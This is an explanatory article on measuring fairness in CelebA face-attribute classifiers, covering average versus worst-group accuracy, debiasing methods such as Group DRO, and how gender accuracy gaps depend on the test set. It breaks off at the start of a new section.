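# Reporting Fairness in Vision Classifiers: Average Accuracy, Worst-Group Accuracy, and Gender and Age Gaps on CelebA

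## CelebA, its labels and its groups

Evaluating the fairness of an image classifier, a program that labels photographs, means checking whether it works equally well for different groups of people. The main figure usually reported is average accuracy, the share of test photographs labelled correctly, but a group can be so small that errors on it barely change the average. Researchers therefore also report accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy, gaps between men and women or between young and old, and scores that combine these measures. Much of this work uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for gender, age, hair colour and other visible traits. On its best-known task, deciding whether a person has blond hair, an ordinary classifier can be right about 95% of the time overall and still be wrong about most blond men.

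An attribute classifier takes in a photograph and outputs a score for one trait. Most classifiers that researchers test on CelebA have two parts, which *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes. A large network, usually a ResNet-50 pretrained on the general photo collection ImageNet, turns the pixels into a list of numbers *h*, called the features. A small final layer multiplies the features by learned weights, adds a constant, and squashes the result into a score between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that the person has the trait. A threshold, normally 0.5, turns the score into a yes or a no, and moving it changes the answers without retraining. Accuracy counts only the yes or no, so a blond man who scores 0.49 is misclassified just as one who scores 0.01 is.

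Developers divide their labelled photographs into three sets. They fit the model's weights on the training set and use the validation set to make choices such as how long to train and which saved version of the model to keep. They use the test set only at the end, to measure the accuracies they publish.

### The photographs and their labels

Liu, Luo and colleagues built CelebA to train and test face-attribute models, not to study fairness (*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, 2014). They selected images from CelebFaces, an existing face dataset, and had a professional labelling company mark each one with 40 yes-or-no attributes and the positions of five facial landmarks. The TensorFlow catalogue lists 202,599 images of 10,177 people in the full dataset, about twenty per person. The attributes include Bald, Eyeglasses, Big_Nose, Blurry and Attractive. None records race (Pale_Skin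 is the nearest), and fairness work on CelebA mostly concerns gender and age.

CelebA's official split is by person. The training set contains the images of the first eight thousand people (162,770 images), the validation set those of another thousand (19,867), and the test set those of the remaining thousand (19,962). No celebrity appears in two sets, so a classifier cannot do well at test time by recognising a face from training. However, a set can contain several photographs of the same person, so the 180 test images of blond men may show fewer than 180 different men.

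Nearly all fairness results on CelebA use groups defined by two of the 40 attributes, "Male" and "Young". Both labels record an annotator's judgement of a picture. Nobody asked the celebrities how they identify, and "Young" is not based on an age in years. Park and He (2026) point out in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* that the documentation gives little information about who assigned these labels, how they resolved ambiguous cases, or how consistently they applied the categories. The original paper is inconsistent about who assigned them: its main text credits the labelling company, while a footnote mentions tags from "users". In work on CelebA, "men" and "women" therefore mean images with "Male" set to yes or no, and "old" means images not labelled "Young". Some of the labels are also clearly wrong, which matters most for the smallest groups.

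### From labels to subgroups

The standard task comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Building it takes three steps.

Sagawa and colleagues chose Blond_Hair as the target label, the attribute the classifier has to predict. They call the other class "dark", but "non-blond" is more accurate because the class contains every image not labelled blond, including images of grey-haired and bald people.

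The protected attribute, the property across which one compares performance, is "Male" here. It divides the images into two demographic groups, all men and all women, regardless of their hair.

A subgroup consists of all images that share a target label and a value of the protected attribute. Two hair classes and two genders give four subgroups. Adding "Young" as a second protected attribute would give eight, and each further binary attribute would double the number.

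Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, give the counts for all three official sets:

| Subgroup | Training | Validation | Test | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 | 48.9% |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 | 37.7% |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 | 12.4% |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 | 0.9% |
| All images | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 | 100% |

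The table shows two overlapping imbalances. Only 14.9% of training images show blond hair, and blond hair is much more common among women (24.2%) than among men (2.0%). Researchers call the second imbalance a spurious correlation, which is a link between the target label and another attribute that holds in the training data but does not define the label. The term "spurious" is slightly misleading here because the link also holds in the test set, where 20.2% of women and 2.3% of men are blond. A classifier can therefore gain average test accuracy by using gender as a hint.

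Researchers call images that follow the correlation bias-aligned and those that go against it bias-conflicting. Blond women are the usual example of bias-aligned images, and blond men of bias-conflicting ones. The terms fit non-blond people less well. Non-blond women go against the link between women and blond hair, yet they are the largest subgroup on CelebA. Only blond men are clearly both bias-conflicting and rare.

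### Why standard training uses gender as a cue

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the weights that make the average loss over the training images as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its target label, *f* is the classifier with weights θ, and the loss ℓ is small when the score is close to the right answer. The formula doesn't include gender, but it weights every image equally, so images of blond men receive 0.85% of the total weight. The classifier can use anything in the image that lowers the average loss.

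Using gender lowers a classifier's average loss, but only in combination with other evidence. Fewer than a quarter of the women are blond, so a classifier using gender alone would do best to answer "non-blond" for everyone, which would be right on 85.1% of the training images. Gender helps with doubtful photographs, where the light is poor, the shade is between blond and brown, or half the hair is out of the frame. In the training set, the odds of being blond are about 0.32 to 1 for a woman and 0.021 to 1 for a man, a ratio of roughly fifteen. Suppose the visible hair is of a kind five times as likely on a blond person as on anyone else. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds by five gives a probability of 0.61 for a woman and 0.09 for a man. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would label the woman blond and the man non-blond on the same hair. These probabilities are correct for data in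 these proportions, and minimising average loss pushes the classifier towards them.

There is good reason to think a classifier can rely on gender even when the hair is clearly visible. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) built a toy problem with one feature that predicts the label almost perfectly and another that merely correlates with it. They gave the second feature four times the scale of the first, which makes it faster to learn, and added 1,200 features of pure noise. Standard training relied mainly on the fast, unreliable feature and used the noise to memorise the exceptions, even though the reliable feature would have sufficed.

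*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for this when the final layer is linear. Fitting such a layer favours small weights, and a cue that varies strongly from image to image needs only a small weight to separate the classes. The fitted layer therefore tends to rely on high-variance cues, even if they are the wrong ones. When the researchers whitened the features of a CelebA model, rescaling them to remove this preference, accuracy on the worst subgroup rose significantly.

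Circumstantial but consistent evidence suggests that gender is such a cue in a face photograph. Liu and colleagues found that the image regions that matter for "Male" spread across the whole face, and their system predicted this label with 98% accuracy, compared with 95% for blond hair. Makeup makes the cue stronger. Park and He report that the "Male" label has a correlation of −0.79 with "Wearing_Lipstick" and −0.67 with "Heavy_Makeup".

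The results on real images are much like those on the toy problem. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the hair task until it classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every subgroup correctly. On the test set, it scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst subgroup. That subgroup must be the blond men, since 41% on any of the other three would have put the average well below 94.8%. The model had memorised the blond men in the training set but learned little that applied to new ones. A stronger penalty on large weights prevented the memorising but did not improve accuracy on the worst subgroup, which was then 40.4% in training and 37.8% at test.

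These figures vary with the training setup. Idrissi and colleagues also used a ResNet-50 and standard training, but tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best worst-subgroup accuracy on the validation set. They reached 79.7%, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points over repeated runs. The term "standard training" specifies only the loss function, and accuracy on blond men depends a good deal on the other training choices.

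### Other targets on the same photographs

Any of the 40 attributes can serve as the target. Besides blond hair, papers commonly use Smiling, Wavy_Hair and High_Cheekbones, with gender or age as the protected attribute. Some use "Young" as the target, with gender as the protected attribute. The tasks differ in difficulty, so a two-point gap does not mean the same thing on all of them. The system of Liu and colleagues scored 92% on smiling, 87% on both high cheekbones and "Young", and 80% on wavy hair.

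Changing the target also changes which cues a classifier can use. When Park and He grouped the attributes by how often they occur together, "Young" was in a cluster with makeup and facial expression, and "Male" was in one with facial hair, body size and signs of ageing. Gender and age are therefore associated in these labels, and both can bias the same task.

"Attractive" is a more suspect target than the other labels because it records the annotators' taste rather than a fact. Park and He found that women receive the label more often than men, but that a cluster of ageing and masculine-coded traits counts more heavily against women. A model could score equally well on both genders by reproducing that double standard.

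### The debiasing methods that recur

A debiasing method is any change to the data, the training or the decision rule that aims to reduce performance differences between groups. The same few methods appear in most comparisons on CelebA.

Reweighting draws images from small subgroups more often, so that all four subgroups appear equally often in training. A given photograph of a blond man then comes up about 52 times as often as one of a non-blond woman. Subsampling discards images until every subgroup is as small as the smallest, which leaves 5,548 of the 162,770 training images. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the highest subgroup loss instead of the average loss, in practice by shifting weight during training towards whichever subgroup has the highest loss. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model briefly, then trains a second on data in which the training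 images the first got wrong are repeated many times. Last-layer retraining, best known as Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), keeps the features of a standard model and refits only the final layer on a small balanced set, on the theory that the features already contain the hair colour and the fault lies in how the final layer combines them. Adversarial training adds a second network that predicts the protected attribute from the features, and alters the features until that prediction fails. Gap penalties add a loss term that grows with the difference in some performance measure between demographic groups.

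Group DRO and subgroup balancing require a gender label for every training image, DFR requires labels only for its small balanced set, and JTT uses none in training. The labels need not be exact. Sagawa and colleagues ran Group DRO with Wearing_Lipstick in place of "Male", plus four irrelevant attributes, and still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original subgroups, compared with 86.7% with the gender label itself.

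Idrissi and colleagues compared seven training methods, including JTT and standard training, and used subgroup labels in the validation set to choose the final model for each. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, worst-subgroup accuracy, averaged over CelebA and three other datasets, fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

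## Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

For the hair task, it is easy to work out how little the smallest subgroup affects average accuracy.

### Average accuracy as a weighted sum

To see what each subgroup contributes to the average, sort the test images by subgroup. If subgroup *g* has $n_g$ images, the classifier gets $c_g$ of them right, and the whole test set has *N* images, then

$$\text{average accuracy} \;=\; \frac{\sum_g c_g}{N} \;=\; \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\cdot\frac{c_g}{n_g} \;=\; \sum_g p_g\, a_g$$

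Here $p_g$ is subgroup $g$'s share of the test set and $a_g$ is the accuracy on that subgroup. If $a_g$ changes, the average changes by $p_g$ times that amount.

Blond men make up 180 of the 19,962 test images, or 0.9%, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and still average 99.1%. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 40% of the images of blond men and 95% of the other images, for an average of 94.5%. If better training raises its accuracy on blond men to 90% and changes nothing else, it gets 90 more images right, and the average rises by 0.45 points. A drop of just under one point in accuracy on non-blond women would cancel that gain in the average.

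Average accuracy also needs a baseline for comparison. A program that answers "non-blond" for every photograph is right on 86.7% of the test set, so an average of 87% on this task is little evidence that a classifier has learned to recognize blond hair.

### Four quantities that papers call "average"

Papers use "average accuracy" or a similar name for at least four quantities. Each is a weighted sum of the same subgroup accuracies, with different weights. The table shows all four for one hypothetical classifier.

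| | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy of the classifier* | *97%* | *99%* | *85%* | *40%* | |
| Weights from test counts | 48.9% | 37.7% | 12.4% | 0.9% | 95.75% |
| Weights from training counts | 44.0% | 41.1% | 14.1% | 0.9% | 95.65% |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 28.2% | 21.8% | 46.6% | 3.4% | 89.91% |
| Unweighted group mean | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 80.25% |

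The invented numbers are realistic. *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes* (Seo, Lee and Han, 2021) reports results for a standard ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, trained on the hair task. The classifier scored 95.70% over all test images, 80.42% as an unweighted mean over groups and 41.02% on its worst group. A paper that reports 96% and another that reports 80% may therefore describe equally good classifiers, if the first averages over images and the second over groups.

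Sagawa and colleagues introduced weights based on training counts for a different dataset, Waterbirds, which consists of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training set appear over water. In the validation and test sets, they split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds to measure accuracy on the rare combinations more precisely. Because this made the mix of groups in the test set different from that in the training set, they replaced the plain average with one that weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set.

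On Waterbirds, average accuracy depends heavily on whether groups are weighted by their share of the training set or the validation set. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that waterbirds on land are 56 of 4,795 training images (1.2%) but 133 of 1,199 validation images (11.1%). A hypothetical classifier that scores 99% on landbirds over land, 80% on landbirds over water, 60% on waterbirds over land and 95% on waterbirds over water would average 96.9% with training weights and 86.8% with validation weights.

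On CelebA the two weightings are nearly the same because, as *ExMap* (2024) notes, the groups have similar shares in all three official sets. They differ when a team alters the training set. Yazdan Parast and colleagues train on a version with equal numbers of blond and non-blond images, which keeps only 12,426 of the 71,629 non-blond women. That set would give blond men a weight of almost 3% instead of 0.9%. Researchers sometimes call the training-weighted figure the "adjusted" average, but in the results of Sagawa and colleagues "adjusted" refers to a change in the training method.

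Class-balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on blond and non-blond people. It corrects for the rarity of blond hair but not for the rarity of men among blond people, since only 180 of the 2,660 blond test images show men.

The unweighted group mean counts every subgroup equally, so it equals the accuracy expected on a balanced test set. Seo and colleagues call it "unbiased accuracy", and Holstege and colleagues call it "equal-group accuracy". The second name is better because a high value does not show that a classifier is unbiased. Yazdan Parast and colleagues also use a reduced version of CelebA with 100 test images from each subgroup, on which the plain average equals the unweighted group mean.

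Comparing these averages roughly separates the causes of the drop in accuracy. In the table, the drop from 95.75% to 89.91% comes from the rarity of blond hair, and the further drop to 80.25% comes from differences between women and men with the same hair label. Seo and colleagues don't use the middle figure. They assume that a target is spuriously correlated with gender when the unweighted group mean is more than about five points below the overall accuracy, and 26 of 32 CelebA attributes meet that test. But a classifier that ignores gender can meet it too. The program that always answers "non-blond" has an overall accuracy of 86.7% and an unweighted group mean of 50%.

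In their experiments, weighting the training images by class, without using gender, raised the unweighted group mean for Pale_Skin from 71.5% to 90.0%. This was close to the 90.6% of Group DRO, which does use gender labels. For blond hair, the same method reached only 83.4%, against 91.4% for Group DRO. The low figure for pale skin was mostly due to a rare class, while the low figure for blond hair had much more to do with gender.

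### The lowest subgroup accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the subgroup accuracies:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} \;=\; \min_g \, a_g$$

For the invented classifier it is 40%, whatever the shares of the groups in the test set.

The ethical case for reporting worst-group accuracy resembles an argument by the philosopher John Rawls, who held that social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. The corresponding rule for classifiers, which decision theorists call a max-min rule, is to prefer the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. The analogy is loose because Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society and people's prospects in life, and a program's failure to recognise someone's hair colour has little effect on their life.

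A max-min rule differs from a demand for equality. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) explains why enforcing equality tends to cause levelling down, which means narrowing a gap by making the better-served group worse off. A developer can equalise performance with the smallest loss of accuracy by changing the classifier's least confident answers in both groups, which improves performance for the disadvantaged group and worsens it for the advantaged one. Worsening the advantaged group's performance does not raise worst-group accuracy, and lowers it only if that group becomes the worst.

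Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, report a case in which a correction narrowed the gap between average and worst-group accuracy but lowered both. They tested CLIP, a model that matches photographs with written descriptions, on CelebA without training it for the task. One version of CLIP averaged 84.3% and scored 78.9% on its worst group, a gap of 5.4 points. Ideal words, an earlier correction that changes how the model represents the descriptions, cut the gap to 2.8 points, but the average fell to 81.0% and the worst-group score to 78.1%. Two other corrections in the same comparison, Orth-Cali and Perception CLIP, also narrowed the gap and lowered both scores.

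A second reason for using the minimum is practical and requires no view about justice. The people whose photographs a classifier meets in use may not come in the proportions of the test set. If the new shares are $q_g$, the new average is

$$\sum_g q_g\, a_g \;\ge\; \min_g a_g$$

because a weighted mean can never be lower than its lowest term. Worst-group accuracy is thus a floor under the average for every possible mix of the groups. If blond men made up 10% of the photographs and the other subgroups kept their relative sizes, the invented classifier would average 90.6%. If every photograph showed a blond man, it would reach the floor of 40%. Jo and colleagues state the condition for this guarantee: only the proportions may change, and the images within each group must stay of the same kind. Blond men photographed in poorer light than those in CelebA could push the accuracy below the floor.

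### Group DRO and the first CelebA results

Sagawa and colleagues made the worst group the training objective as well as the test measure. Written like the formula for standard training, the Group DRO objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Among common training methods, standard training corresponds to average accuracy, weighting the subgroups equally corresponds to the unweighted mean of the subgroup accuracies, and Group DRO corresponds to worst-group accuracy. At every step, Group DRO multiplies each subgroup's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with that subgroup's loss, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

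In the first attempt, which used the usual settings and 50 passes through the training set, Group DRO gave almost exactly the same result as standard training. The network memorised the training images under both methods, which brought the loss close to zero in all four subgroups. Minimising the highest of those losses then had little effect on the network.

Sagawa and colleagues' remedy was to keep the network from fitting the training set perfectly. They either made the penalty on large weights a thousand times stronger or stopped training after a single pass through the data. In a final comparison, they searched over penalties and training lengths and chose the stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table gives test accuracies.

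| Training setup | Standard training: average | Standard training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, 50 passes | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| One pass | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Best settings from a search | 94.9% | 47.8% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

In the columns for standard training, average accuracy is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. The four averages are within 1.2 points of each other, but the worst-group accuracies span almost 23 points. The model with the highest average has the second-lowest worst-group accuracy.

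With the strong penalty, average accuracy is 2.3 points lower under Group DRO than under standard training, which means about 460 more errors on the test set. Because Group DRO also classified at least 88 more blond men correctly, it must have misclassified about 550 more photographs of other people, or five or six for each additional blond man it got right. Group DRO is therefore the worse choice if all errors matter equally, but the better one if it matters more that the classifier works for everybody.

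A network's training loss understates how badly it does on new images from a small group. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each subgroup's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the subgroup and *C* is a constant the developer chooses. The term is about seven times as large for blond men as for non-blond women. Under the strong penalty, adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8% and barely changed the average.

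They also compared Group DRO with reweighting, using the best settings for each. Both had an average accuracy of 92.9%, but worst-group accuracy was 83.3% with reweighting and 88.9% with Group DRO. Reweighting gives the subgroups equal weight, but some can still be harder to learn, so the lowest accuracy can remain well below the others.

### Later results on the same task

Most papers on the hair task still print these two columns. Jo and colleagues compare twelve methods, eight of which appear here in order of worst-group accuracy:

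| Method | Gender labels needed for | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | neither set | 94.9% | 47.7% |
| DFR | training and validation | 90.6% | 80.7% |
| JTT | validation | 88.1% | 81.5% |
| LEIA | validation | 95.2% | 85.0% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 92.6% | 89.3% |
| SSA | validation | 92.8% | 89.8% |
| POTER | validation | 91.2% | 90.4% |
| PDE | training and validation | 92.0% | 91.0% |

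Four of these methods have not been described yet. LEIA finds the directions in feature space along which a trained model's errors concentrate and applies a small correction there. SSA predicts the missing gender labels of the training images, then runs Group DRO with the predicted labels. POTER, from Jo and colleagues, weights each training image by how closely it resembles validation images from the groups the method is meant to help. PDE starts training on a small balanced subset and gradually adds the other images.

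PDE has the highest worst-group accuracy in the table, and Group DRO, published seven years ago, is still within two points of it. Standard training is far behind at 47.7%, though careful tuning can close much of the gap. LEIA has the highest average accuracy, slightly above that of standard training.

Readers can use the worst-group accuracy to check what kind of average a table contains. If the worst of four subgroups has accuracy *w*, the unweighted group mean is at most (300 + *w*)/4, its value when the other three are at 100%. Standard training has a worst-group accuracy of 47.7%, so its unweighted mean cannot exceed 86.9%. The reported average of 94.9% must therefore give more weight to the large groups.

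The check does not show which kind of average Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report for CLIP, and the comparison with a program that always answers "non-blond" depends on it. If their average weights each group by its number of test images, plain CLIP scores 84.3%, below the program's 86.7%. If it is an unweighted group mean, the program scores only 50% and CLIP is far better. Worst-group accuracy is the same under either weighting, at 78.9% for CLIP and zero for the program.

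Their own correction, DAT, rescales CLIP's scores according to how typical an image is of each group. Its effect depends on the version of CLIP. With the smaller image model (ViT-B/32), average accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.1%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 78.9% to 78.5%. With the larger model (ViT-L/14), average accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.5% and worst-group accuracy from 73.4% to 84.9%. They report a gap of 1.19 points between the average and worst-group accuracy of the corrected ViT-L/14, but the two figures differ by 1.60.

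The choice of training images can change both average and worst-group accuracy, even when the task and test set stay the same. *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (Zhang, He and colleagues) uses 20,000 CelebA images for training, 90% of which follow a chosen correlation, and tests on the full official test set. For blond hair and gender, its standard training averages 84.2% and reaches 73.3% on the worst group, compared with 94.9% and 47.7% in the table above. The low average may be due to how the groups are weighted in the test set. If the chosen correlation links blond hair with women, non-blond women are rare in training but make up 49% of the test images, so each point of accuracy lost on them lowers the average by about half a point.

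### Which groups the minimum covers

Worst-group accuracy depends on how one divides the images into groups. The same invented classifier gives four different answers:

| Division | Accuracies | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| None | everyone 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Gender | women 94.6%, men 97.6% | 94.6% (women) |
| Hair | non-blond 97.9%, blond 82.0% | 82.0% (blond people) |
| Hair and gender | 97%, 99%, 85%, 40% | 40% (blond men) |

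Worst-group accuracy is 94.6% when measured across demographic groups, with the classifier slightly less accurate for women than for men. Measured across subgroups, it falls to 40%, and the lowest accuracy is among men. Both results are correct, because 97.7% of the men in the test set are not blond and the classifier is almost always right about them, which keeps accuracy high for men as a group. The term "worst group" does not specify which division an author is using, although the CelebA tables discussed so far all use subgroups.

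Splitting groups can lower worst-group accuracy or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. A group's accuracy is a weighted mean of the accuracies of its parts, so at least one part does no better than the whole. It is therefore unfair to compare worst-group accuracy over four groups with worst-group accuracy over the eight used in benchmarks that consider gender and age together, such as MultiCelebA.

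Adding a second attribute to the group definition can raise or lower the unweighted group mean. For standard training on blond hair, Seo and colleagues reported a mean of 80.4% with groups based on gender alone, 78.4% when Young was added, and 83.6% when Heavy_Makeup was added instead. Standard training uses none of these attributes, so the differences come only from how the groups were defined.

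Dividing the test set into finer groups reveals more differences in accuracy, until the groups become too small to measure. Seo and colleagues dropped seven target attributes, including Bald and Mustache, because the smallest group formed by combining each attribute with gender had fewer than ten test images.

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, makes the best-known argument for dividing results by more than one attribute. They tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female, and reported the results by gender and skin type together. The programs made the most errors on darker-skinned women, and figures for all women or for all darker-skinned people would have understated that error rate. Sagawa and colleagues cite the study among their reasons for regarding low accuracy on a particular group as a question of equity.

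### Objections to using the minimum

Worst-group accuracy does not measure performance on the other groups. POTER is 5.4 points ahead of LEIA on the worst group and 4.0 points behind on average. If blond men are the worst group for both, POTER classifies about ten more of their photographs correctly but makes about 800 more errors overall. Ranking the two methods by worst-group accuracy alone leaves out those additional errors.

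The usual reply is to report the average next to the minimum, which limits what the other accuracies can be. If the average is *A* and the minimum is *m*, a group with share $p_g$ of the test set cannot have an accuracy above $m + (A - m)/p_g$. For POTER, neither non-blond women nor non-blond men can be above about 92.5%. The limit is weaker for smaller groups. Blond women are 12.4% of the test set, and given POTER's two figures, they could have almost any accuracy between 90.4% and 97%.

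Holstege and colleagues report the unweighted group mean instead, to check whether a gain for the worst group comes with lower accuracy for the others. This check is not reliable. If a method adds 40 points for blond men and takes 10 points from each of the other three subgroups, the unweighted group mean rises by 2.5 points, while the average over all test images falls by about 9.5. The simplest solution is to publish all four subgroup accuracies. Zhang and colleagues do this for a standard classifier of smiling: 95.4% for smiling women, 98.6% for non-smiling men, 81.7% for non-smiling women and 70.1% for smiling men. The classifier is less accurate for women when they are not smiling and for men when they are, which the minimum of 70.1% does not show.

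Two models can also have different worst groups. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues found that too large a value of *C* improved accuracy on the small groups but reduced it on large ones such as landbirds on land. When the worst group changes, the difference between the two minima does not measure the change in either group's accuracy. Large gains are still easy to interpret. If blond men were at 41% and the new minimum is 87%, blond men have gained at least 46 points, whichever group is now the worst. But the 0.6-point difference between POTER and PDE could be between blond men in one model and blond women in the other. The lowest of several noisy estimates also tends to be too low. Naming the worst group next to its accuracy would show whether the two figures describe the same group, and it requires no extra measurement.

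Worst-group accuracy also covers only labelled groups. CelebA has no label for race, so no CelebA result can show whether a classifier works equally well for people of different races. Accuracy on a labelled group can also hide low accuracy on part of that group. A classifier that is right on 90% of the 180 photographs of blond men makes 18 errors. If 20 of those photographs shared some unlabelled trait, all 18 errors could fall among them, and accuracy on those 20 would be 10%.

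Seo and colleagues tested how far improvements extend beyond the labelled groups. They trained Group DRO with gender labels only, then formed the test groups from hair, gender and one further attribute, repeating this for 25 different attributes. The unweighted group mean, averaged over the 25 divisions, was 90.8%, compared with 79.1% for standard training, so Group DRO kept almost all of its improvement on blond hair. It kept less on Double_Chin, where its mean fell from 83.2% when the test groups used gender alone to 78.5% over the 25 divisions. Seo and colleagues' own method, which finds groups by clustering the images' features and uses no gender labels, fell only from 82.9% to 81.7%. This mildly supports looking for groups in the features as well as in the labels. But these figures are averages over groups and then over attributes, so they could easily hide low accuracy on one group.

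A low worst-group accuracy does not by itself show unequal treatment. The program that always answers "non-blond" has a worst-group accuracy of zero, yet it gives women and men with the same hair the same answer. Pale skin is a less extreme case, since weighting by class alone raised worst-group accuracy from 36.6% to 85.4%, close to Group DRO's 87.7%. Worst-group accuracy mixes the difficulty of a class with the difference between the genders. Separating them requires comparing women and men with the same target label.

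## How a gender gap or an age gap is computed

A gender gap is the difference between a classifier's performance on women and its performance on men. An age gap compares young and old people in the same way. Researchers measure performance by accuracy, the error rate on one class, the share of people who get a certain prediction, or how well the classifier's scores rank the images. The same classifier can have no gap on one of these measures and a large gap on another.

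An invented hair classifier illustrates the differences. It is right on 98% of blond women and non-blond men, but only 82% of blond men and non-blond women. Yazdan Parast and colleagues built a training set that could plausibly produce this pattern. It contains 5,000 blond women and 5,000 non-blond men, but only 100 blond men and 100 non-blond women, so a classifier could get 98% of its training images right by predicting hair color from gender alone.

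### Differences and ratios in accuracy

The simplest version subtracts one group's accuracy from the other's:

$$\text{signed accuracy gap} = A_w - A_m, \qquad \text{absolute accuracy gap} = |A_w - A_m|$$

Here $A_w$ is the share of all test images of women that the classifier gets right, and $A_m$ is the same share for men. A positive signed gap means that the classifier is more accurate for women. Most papers print the absolute gap, which doesn't show which gender the classifier is less accurate for. Signed gaps can also cancel when averaged across classifiers. If one classifier is five points more accurate for women and another is five points more accurate for men, their mean signed gap is zero and their mean absolute gap is five points.

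With more than two groups, the gap is usually the highest group accuracy minus the lowest. *TARA* (Paul, Hadzic and colleagues, 2020) defines the accuracy gap this way. For two groups, this equals the absolute difference between their accuracies. Like worst-group accuracy, the gap cannot improve when groups are split and may get worse, so a gap over four gender-and-age groups is not comparable with a gap over two groups.

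Subtracting the lowest group accuracy from the highest ignores every group in between. Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, use the standard deviation of the group accuracies instead. They train without gender or age labels, and use this measure to find other attributes on which a model's accuracy is uneven. With two groups, the standard deviation adds no information, because it is half the gap, or about 0.71 times the gap if the formula divides by the number of groups minus one. A 12-point gap can appear in a table as a standard deviation of 6 or 8.5 points.

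Other authors divide. The accuracy ratio is the lower accuracy divided by the higher one, so 1 means equality. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, take the logarithm of the largest ratio between any two groups and call it the maximum accuracy disparity:

$$\epsilon = \max_{j,k}\; \log \frac{A_j}{A_k}$$

They trained a classifier on CelebA to predict gender and tested it on photographs from Twitter, news media and protests, divided into 14 groups by race and gender. Its accuracy was highest for white women, at 95.8%, and lowest for East Asian men, at 65.3%. That is a difference of 30.5 points, a ratio of 0.68 and a disparity of 0.166. The paper's formula doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but the printed values fit base 10. With natural logarithms, the disparity would be 0.383. The classifier trained on their own racially balanced dataset had a printed disparity of 0.055.

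A ratio of accuracies makes a gap look small when both accuracies are high. If a classifier is right on 99% of men and 98% of women, the accuracy ratio is about 0.99, but the error rate for women is twice the rate for men. Readers therefore need to know whether a paper's ratio compares accuracies or error rates.

### Why the accuracy gap depends on the test set

Suppose a balanced test set has 100 images from each subgroup. The 98/82 classifier gets 98 blond women and 82 non-blond women right, or 180 of 200 women. It also gets 180 of 200 men right. Accuracy is 90% for both genders, so the accuracy gap is zero.

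On CelebA's official test set, the same classifier, with the same accuracy on each of the four subgroups, would correctly classify about 10,439 of 12,247 women (85.2%) and 7,532 of 7,715 men (97.6%). The accuracy gap would now be 12.4 points in favour of men.

The cause is the share of each gender that is blond. The classifier is weak on non-blond women, who are 80% of the women in the test set. It is equally weak on blond men, but they are only 2.3% of the men. If $b_w$ and $b_m$ are the blond shares of women and men, the gap in points is

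$$A_w - A_m = (82 + 16\,b_w) - (98 - 16\,b_m) = 16\,(b_w + b_m - 1)$$

In the balanced set, half of the women and half of the men are blond, so the gap is zero. In CelebA, 20.2% of the women and 2.3% of the men are blond, which gives a gap of −12.4 points, in favour of men. If 80% of the women and 70% of the men were blond, the classifier would be eight points more accurate on women. Its gap can range from 16 points in favour of men to 16 points in favour of women, depending on the test set.

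A classifier can also have an accuracy gap when it treats the genders identically. Suppose it recognises 80% of blond people and 98% of non-blond people, whatever their gender. It is then 3.2 points less accurate for women on the CelebA test set, because a larger share of the women are blond. In the extreme case, a classifier that always predicts "non-blond" is right on 79.8% of women and 97.7% of men, a gap of 17.9 points.

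Paul and colleagues write that equal error rates for people with the same label lead to equal accuracy. This holds on their test set, which contains equal numbers of each label for both genders, but not on CelebA's official test set, as these two examples show.

An accuracy gap on the official test set is still useful because it measures the difference in how often women and men would get a wrong answer if the photographs came in CelebA's proportions. But it does not show whether the classifier responds to gender.

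### Comparing people with the same target label

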